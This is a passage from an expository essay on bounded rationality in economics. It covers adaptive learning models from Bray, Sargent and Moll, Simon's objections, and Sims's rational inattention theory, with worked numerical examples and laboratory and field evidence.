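If everyone expects a price of β, the actual price averages a + bβ. The expectation is right on average only if β = a + bβ, which gives β = a/(1 − b). With a = 5 and b = 0.7, this is about 16.7. People with rational expectations know this number from the start. In Bray's model, people instead expect the price to equal the average of past prices.

If they begin by expecting 2, the price averages 6.4, so they raise their expectation, which raises the price further. But the price rises by only 0.7 for each increase of 1 in their expectation, so the gap between the two gradually closes. Bray proved that their expectation converges to a/(1 − b) whenever b is below 1. If b is above 1, the price moves by more than the expectation does, and the gap never closes.

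Even when beliefs converge, they can take a very long time. QuantEcon's free online lecture *1993 Prospects for Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics* simulates the market with people who give their initial belief the weight of 50 observed prices. After t periods, roughly (50/(t + 50))^(1 − b) of the initial error remains.

| Periods | Error left if b = 0 | Error left if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 81% |
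| 400 | 11% | 52% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 25% |

With b = 0.7, people who began by expecting 2 expect only about 9 after 400 periods, or 33 years if a period is a month.

While they are learning, their method is also wrong. Averaging past prices works well if the true average is constant, but their own learning keeps changing it. An outsider who understood how they learn could forecast better. Yet if everyone adopted the outsider's method, prices would behave differently and that method would be wrong too. Bray and Kreps showed in 1987 that repeating this correction leads, in the limit, back to a form of rational expectations. This regress resembles the one about deliberation, except that we know where it ends. Bray and Kreps advised against following it that far if the aim is to describe bounded rationality.

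### Learning as a way to choose an equilibrium

Some models have several rational-expectations equilibria, and learning may show which one to expect. In one such model, people save by holding money and the government prints more of it to cover a deficit. With the numbers from an experiment by Ramon Marimon and Shyam Sunder, if everyone expects prices to multiply by π each period, prices actually multiply by (6 − π)/(4 − π). Expectations of 2 and 3 are both self-fulfilling.

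Under rational expectations, inflation that starts anywhere above 2 tends towards 3. When people learn instead, those who expect 2.5 see prices multiply by 2.33, lower their expectation, and continue down towards 2. Only expectations that start above 3 move away from both equilibria. Marimon and Sunder reported in 1993 that their laboratory subjects also ended up near the low-inflation equilibrium.

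That is good evidence for learning in this economy, but it does not generalise easily. In a model with two currencies, any exchange rate is an equilibrium. Learning leads to one of them, but which one depends on people's initial beliefs. Sargent liked using learning to select equilibria, but doubted that it described how economies actually reach them. He admitted that this was inconsistent, and that he liked the selected equilibria partly because they already seemed sensible to him.

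### What Sargent thought had failed

In the book's closing chapter, *Applications*, Sargent judges that learning models fall far short of a theory of transitions. The people in these models face stable surroundings and easier statistical problems than students meet in an econometrics course.

Results also depend on the details of the learning rule. In 1990 Marimon, Ellen McGrattan and Sargent simulated traders who learned using a classifier system. In one of their economies, the traders settled on a pattern that is not an equilibrium for patient people. QuantEcon attributes this to how the method assigns credit for past actions, which makes the traders behave as if they were very impatient. A genetic algorithm found the true equilibrium in 25 of 30 runs.

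Sargent also complains about free parameters. A learning model needs an initial belief and a rule for how fast beliefs change. If beliefs converge, both affect only the early data. He knew of one serious attempt to estimate such a model in macroeconomics, by Heetaik Chung in 1990.

In QuantEcon's version of Bray's market, if everything else is known, a long run of prices determines the initial belief to within about 0.4 either way, though further data never narrow the range. It is much harder to tell a and b apart, because once beliefs stop moving, any pair of values with the same a/(1 − b) predicts the same average price. QuantEcon simulated 20 markets in which people started with the correct belief and b was 0.7. Even with 50,000 observations, none of the samples was enough to reject a value of 0.75 for b.

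After 1993, economists avoided part of this problem by assuming that people give new observations a constant weight, as someone who suspects the world is changing might. Beliefs then never settle, so economists can keep learning from new data how people learn, but only slowly. American quarterly data since the Second World War provide about 300 observations. In QuantEcon's simulations, 500 observations are too few to distinguish a weight of 5% from one of 8%, and 5,000 are enough in only 60% of samples.

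Researchers therefore looked for direct evidence on beliefs. In 2006 Sargent, Noah Williams and Tao Zha estimated a model in which the American government keeps relearning the relation between inflation and unemployment. The model fitted the data only if the government's beliefs were implausibly volatile. In 2009 Giacomo Carboni and Martin Ellison required those beliefs to match the Federal Reserve's own forecasts. This cut one of the estimated variances about fiftyfold, and the model could still explain the rise and fall of inflation. In 2016 Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that people give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through, and that young people revise their expectations fastest.

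### Adaptive learning in 2025 and 2026

Learning from past data in this way is called adaptive learning. Macroeconomists now routinely use it to test whether people could plausibly reach an equilibrium. Bray's condition that b must be below 1 is a simple case of the standard test, which George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja set out systematically in 2001.

Many macroeconomic models still assume rational expectations, however, and the assumption has become harder to work with. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2025) criticises its use in models whose households differ in income and wealth. Interest rates in these models depend on how wealth is distributed across the population, so a household with rational expectations that is considering a mortgage must forecast the entire distribution, although it cares only about the interest rate. Economists have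 nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation" because it is so complex, and they struggle to solve it even with their best computational methods. Moll finds it implausible that households solve the same problem.

Moll's remedy resembles Sargent's. People would still optimise and markets would still clear, but people would forecast prices directly. Moll requires that the model of how they forecast be practical to compute and fit the evidence on what people expect. People's beliefs must also respond when policy changes, because otherwise economists could not use the model to compare policies. His candidates include adaptive learning and reinforcement learning, a method from computer science in which a program learns from rewards which actions pay. He does not choose among them, and writes that he knows the problem but not the solution. His publications for 2026 include *Mean Field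 Games without Rational Expectations*, written with the mathematician Lenya Ryzhik.

Moll's argument is stronger than the general complaint that people aren't so clever. Economists originally valued rational expectations partly because it made models easy to compute and test, but in these models it makes both hard.

### Simon's objections

Simon disliked both programmes. He read a draft of Rubinstein's book, and Rubinstein printed parts of Simon's letters of December 1996 and February 1997 in the book's last chapter. Simon complained that Rubinstein had built his models from the armchair and ignored decades of work in psychology and artificial intelligence on how people solve problems. "At the moment we don't need more models; we need evidence", he wrote. He wanted to know which procedures people use and what economic consequences follow. He also thought that game theory's real lesson was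 that rationality becomes ill-defined once people try to outguess each other.

Rubinstein replied that he and Simon disagreed about what economic theory is for. Simon expected it to predict behaviour or guide advice, while Rubinstein wanted it to clarify the connections between ideas that people use when they think about economic life, much as a logician studies truth without predicting how anyone will argue. On this view, satisficing is interesting because it sounds like a reasonable part of decision making, whether or not surveys show that it is common. But Rubinstein agreed that departures from rationality need some basis in observation. Rubinstein (2018) took the same view of theory in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describing it as a collection of stories that are not meant to predict the future.

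This is a fair defence of the machine game as a piece of logic. If people discard threats they never use, cooperation requires them to use their threats now and then, and we don't need an experiment to establish that. But in the introduction to the 1998 book, Rubinstein also hoped that such models would explain economic phenomena that nothing else could. That requires finding out whether people do discard unused threats, so Simon's demand for evidence still applies.

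Simon also wrote to Sargent after seeing the manuscript of his book. According to QuantEcon's *A Peculiar Definition of Bounded Rationality*, he advised Sargent not to call the project bounded rationality, and found it preposterous to pretend that people act like econometricians. QuantEcon records no reply, but Sargent kept the title. In *Sargent versus Simon* (1997), the historian of economics Esther-Mirjam Sent notes the irony that rational expectations and bounded rationality both came from what is now Carnegie Mellon University, where Muth and Simon were colleagues. She concludes that Sargent and Simon meant different things by both bounded rationality and artificial intelligence.

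Simon's charge is unfair to Bray's model, where people only average past prices, but it fits other models in Sargent's book much better. In some of those, people re-estimate a system of equations every period and then use the results to solve a dynamic programme. Most economists would do less calculation than that before deciding how much to invest.

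## What does rational inattention explain, and what does it leave out?

Sargent's learners do not know how the economy works, but they take in every price they see. The macroeconomist Christopher Sims dropped that assumption in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003). He proposed that people can act only on information that reaches them through a channel of limited capacity, however much they could look up. Matějka and Sims (2011) note in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems* that anyone with an internet connection could check interest rates daily and fine-tune the balance in their current account, but most people don't.

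Rational inattention is the theory that people choose what to attend to because they can process only so much information, or because processing it takes effort. Stigler's buyer has to search for a price, whereas Sims's buyer already has the price on her screen but needs effort to take it in. She can also choose what form the information takes. Someone worried about bank charges might glance to see whether her balance is negative, and read the figure carefully only if it is.

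### Measuring attention

Sims took his measure from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which engineers use to rate modems and internet connections. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible states of the world have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. The mutual information between a signal and the world is the entropy before the signal arrives minus the average entropy afterwards. If a friend reports the toss of a fair coin and is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information.

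Sims originally assumed a fixed limit on how much information a person can process. According to *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), most later models instead subtract λ from her utility for each unit she processes, so she chooses how much information to process as well as which information.

Suppose a shopkeeper's best price is normally distributed around its usual level with a variance of 16, and she loses the square of any error. Reducing the variance to v takes ½ ln(16/v) nats. If each nat costs 8, she minimises

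v + 4 ln(16/v),

which gives v = 4. She processes ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. Her total loss is 9.5, compared with 16 if she never looks. Because she knows that her signal is noisy, she gives it a weight of 1 − 4/16, or 75%. When the best price rises by 4, she raises hers by 3 on average, with some random error.

| Cost per nat | Remaining variance | Attention in bits | Average response to a change |
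|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 16 | 8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 32 or more | 16 | 0 | 0% |

At a cost of 32 or more, she ignores the variable and keeps her usual price.

A fixed capacity and a fixed cost per unit of information give the same answer in this example, but different answers if the variance of the best price changes. Suppose it rises from 16 to 64. A shopkeeper limited to one bit still cuts the variance to a quarter, now 16, and still responds to 75% of any change in the best price. A shopkeeper who pays 8 per nat buys a second bit, which cuts the variance to 4, and responds to 94% of any change.

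### Slow and noisy reactions

Limited attention delays responses to change. Suppose the best price drifts, moving each month by a random amount with a variance of 12, and the shopkeeper can process one bit a month. Her uncertainty about the best price has a variance of 16 at the start of each month and 4 at the end. If the best price jumps by 10 and stays there, her price has risen on average by 7.5 after the first month's signal, 9.4 after the second and 9.8 after the third. If she can process only a tenth of a bit a month, she closes 13% of the gap each month and takes five months to get halfway. Her misreadings fade at the same rate, so an error made in one month still affects her price in the next.

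Sims wanted this mixture of delay and noise. Macroeconomists had matched the slow movement of prices and spending by adding several obstacles to their models, such as costs of changing prices. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), Sims argues that limited capacity could produce the same slow movement with many fewer free parameters. People who learn adaptively also react slowly, but because they are still working out how the economy behaves. The shopkeeper here knows exactly how her best price behaves, but reacts slowly because her capacity is limited.

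### Choosing between options

Many choices are between separate options, such as hiring someone or not. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that when information has a price of λ per nat, a person in state x should choose option i with probability

P(i | x) = P(i) exp(U(i, x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) exp(U(j, x)/λ).

U(i, x) is the payoff from option i in state x, and P(i) is the probability, before she learns anything about the state, that she will choose i. Without the P terms, this is the logit formula that economists have long used for choices with a random element. The P terms make her more likely to choose options that looked good in advance. These terms are part of the solution, so they change when her beliefs or options change.

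For example, suppose an employer gains 10 by hiring a good applicant, loses 10 by hiring a bad one, and pays 10 per nat of information to study applications. If half of all applicants are good, she hires 73% of the good ones and 27% of the bad ones. If she believes that only 40% of some group are good, she hires 52% of its good applicants and 13% of its bad ones, so belonging to that group lowers a good applicant's chances by 21 percentage points. If she thinks that 27% or fewer of the group are good, she rejects them all without reading their applications, and if she thinks that 73% or more are good, she hires them all without reading any.

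Vojtěch Bartoš and three colleagues, including Matějka, tested this in a field experiment published in 2016. They answered advertisements for jobs and flats under invented names and recorded whether the employer or landlord opened a link to more information. Maćkowiak and colleagues report that employers, who reject most applicants, paid less attention to the negatively stereotyped group, while landlords, who accept most applicants, paid it more. The theory predicts this reversal, which simple reluctance to read about a disliked group would not produce.

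### Why a firm might ignore the economy

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt (2009) wrote the best-known macroeconomic application, *Optimal Sticky Prices Under Rational Inattention*, to explain why individual prices change often and by large amounts while the general price level responds slowly to monetary policy. In their model, each firm can change its price every quarter at no cost, but it can process only 3 bits of information a quarter, which it divides between its own conditions and those of the whole economy.

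Price changes in American data average 9.7% in size when temporary sales are left out. Matching this in a rational inattention model required making each firm's own conditions 11.8 times as volatile as total spending in the economy. Firms in the model then give 96% of their attention to their own conditions and 4% to total spending. Their price changes average 9.6% and closely follow their own costs and demand, but their prices respond weakly and late to a change in total spending.

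The 4% amounts to only 0.12 bits a quarter, close to the shopkeeper's tenth of a bit. If other firms hardly react to a rise in spending, the price level hardly moves, so each firm has less reason to raise its own price or watch the aggregate.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt had no independent evidence for the figure of 3 bits, which they chose so that firms would set prices close to the best ones. The ranking of the two kinds of news has better support. A 2009 study of American sectors, which Maćkowiak and colleagues summarise, found that prices respond faster to news about their own sector than to news about the whole economy, and fastest in the most volatile sectors.

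The model also has prices changing every quarter, whereas shop prices often stay fixed for a while, jump, and then return to exactly the old figure. Matějka and Sims show that limited attention can explain this too. They prove that when the best price varies continuously within a bounded range, a person with limited capacity will, under fairly general conditions, use only a finite number of prices. Distinguishing a best price of 10.1 from one of 10.2 would take attention that she can better use to avoid large errors.

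### Does attention rise with inflation?

Rational inattention predicts that people follow inflation more closely when it is volatile. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found in 2015 that expectations adjusted faster during the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s than in the calmer decades that followed. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because expectations can also adjust faster when attention is fixed. Suppose the shopkeeper always gets a signal with the same amount of noise, which has a variance of 5.3 in the original example. When the variance of the best price rises from 16 to 64, her prior knowledge becomes less reliable, so she relies more on the signal. Her response rises from 75% to 92%, almost the same as the 94% of a shopkeeper who takes in another bit of information.

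Better evidence comes from cases where people have more to gain from being well informed. Some Brazilian forecasters revise their inflation forecasts whenever they choose and also enter a monthly forecasting contest. In 2019 Wagner Gaglianone and colleagues found that more of them update on contest days and that those who do are more accurate, even though inflation is no more volatile on those days. Coibion and colleagues surveyed managers in New Zealand and reported in 2018 that those who expected to change their prices soon or faced more competitors knew more about the economy.

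But people do not always pay more attention when it is more useful. Maćkowiak and colleagues cite a 2016 study which found that investors logged in to their accounts less often after the market had fallen and when it was volatile. The theory usually predicts that they would look more often at those times. They may have wanted to avoid bad news.

### Testing the theory without knowing the cost

In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014), Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean developed a test of rational inattention that works even though nobody can observe what attention costs a person. Without such a test, a critic might suspect that any behaviour could be explained by assuming some cost. An experimenter who knows the true state records how often a person takes each action in each state. The person's choices fit the theory for some cost of information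 if and only if they meet two conditions.

The first condition is that she uses what she learns. Given how likely each state is when she takes an action, no other action would pay her more on average. The second is that she could not raise her total payoff by swapping her information between problems. Suppose she is right 80% of the time when the prize is 5 and 60% of the time when an equally hard problem pays 95. She earns 61 on average from the two together. If she swapped her information between them, she would earn 79 for the same total cost of attention, whatever the cost function, so no cost function can explain her choices.

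In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) applied these conditions in the laboratory. They showed students a screen of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how many were red. The students had no time limit and could have counted the balls, but few did.

In one experiment, 52 students had to judge whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, and 81% of the students did not significantly violate either condition. The test is fairly easy to pass, since the second condition requires only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises. But the rise in average accuracy is inconsistent with a fixed capacity, under which a higher reward could not raise accuracy.

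Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, with 28 students, is harder to explain without attention that responds to incentives. The students chose between a safe option and a risky one that was only slightly better in one of two states, so they had little reason to work out the state by looking at the balls. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that gave 100 points in the other state and nothing in the state where the risky option was better. This made the state worth finding out, and students who found that the third option would give nothing often took the risky one. They chose the risky option in its better state 56% of the time, up from 28%. If people had random tastes, or a fixed amount of noise in their perception, adding an option could not make an existing one more popular.

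### Where Shannon's measure fails

The Shannon cost fits much less well. It has one unknown, λ, so accuracy at one reward determines accuracy at every other. If a typical student is right 67% of the time for 5 points, the logit formula implies about one mistake in 700,000 for 95 points. Students were actually wrong one time in four. This calculation ignores differences between students, but the same problem appears within individual students. In 221 comparisons of a student's accuracy at different reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula implies in 66 and significantly faster in 8.

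Dean and Neligh also varied how likely each state was. The employer in the example hires less often when only 40% of applicants are good instead of half, but 73% of the people she hires are good in both cases because she has to be just as sure before hiring. Under the Shannon cost, students should likewise stay exactly as sure after each choice when the odds change, or else stop looking and always choose the likelier answer. Students who still had reason to look mostly stayed about as sure as before, but only around 30% of those who should have stopped looking always chose the likelier answer.

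The clearest failure of the Shannon model came when 23 students had to say whether a screen showed more than 50 red balls. The Shannon cost depends only on how much they learn about the answer, so the model predicts that they would do no better with 60 red balls than with 51. But each extra ball away from 50 raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that Shannon's measure suits people who can ask exactly the question they need answered, such as which colour is more common, which a student looking at a screen of balls cannot do. This defence is reasonable, but it means an economist has to know how information reaches people before choosing a cost function.

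Other cost functions fix both faults. If the cost is mutual information raised to a power greater than one, each further bit costs more than the last, and accuracy rises more slowly with the reward. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford group similar states into overlapping neighbourhoods and assign a higher cost to telling apart states that share a neighbourhood. In the published version of their study, Dean and Neligh (2023) found that a cost function with both kinds of flexibility fitted best.

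The simple logit rule no longer holds under these changes, but people still pay more attention when more is at stake. Other results are more sensitive to such changes. Stephen Morris and Ming Yang found in 2019 that when people try to coordinate, how hard it is to tell similar states apart can determine whether there is one equilibrium or several.

### Does the theory escape the regress?

Before she reads any applications, the employer must know what share of applicants are good, how much good and bad applicants are worth to her, and her cost of attention. She must then work out the best way to read. The theory includes a cost for reading but none for these earlier steps, so it faces the same regress problem as Conlisk's model of deliberation.

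Maćkowiak and colleagues answer that rational inattention is an as-if model, and like Rubinstein they rely on repetition. A manager who reads hundreds of applications a day knows what to look for, but a driver is unlikely to pick out just the facts that matter most when the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. Caplin and Dean's conditions suit this reply because they test whether behaviour fits the theory without assuming that anyone consciously optimised.

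The reply requires that experience teach people how to use their attention, but in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) give some reason to doubt that it does. They varied the reward for accuracy in several tasks and asked people what they would pay to make the task easier. If an easier task makes someone 20 percentage points more accurate, each extra dollar of reward should raise what she will pay by about 20 cents. People offered more as the reward rose, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had judged their own attention correctly. Practice and feedback did not necessarily remove the error.

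Rational inattention would leave out the effort of calculation even if people adapted perfectly. Someone whose beliefs obey the laws of probability already gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so her uncertainty about it, measured by entropy, is zero, and the theory implies that learning it takes no effort. An economist could follow Lipman and let her be unsure whether a 500-digit number is prime. But if she thinks the chances are even for both that number and a three-digit one, either answer gives her one bit of information, although the three-digit number takes far less work to check.

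Sims made a similar point about research. A drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the two possible results are equally likely in each case, either action gives her one bit of information, but Sims thought it unhelpful to treat them as drawing on the same limited capacity. His warning was about costly investigation, but it applies equally to thinking that takes a lot of effort.

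Chess separates thinking from gathering information, because both players can see everything relevant on the board. In *A Check for Rational Inattention* (2024), Greg Howard used millions of online moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the disadvantage of having less time for later ones. Strong players balanced the two, while weak players spent too long on each move. Players also departed further from the optimum when they had less time. This supports the idea that skilled people can learn how much to think, but it is evidence about Conlisk's deliberation cost rather than about how much information people can take in, which is measured in Shannon's bits.
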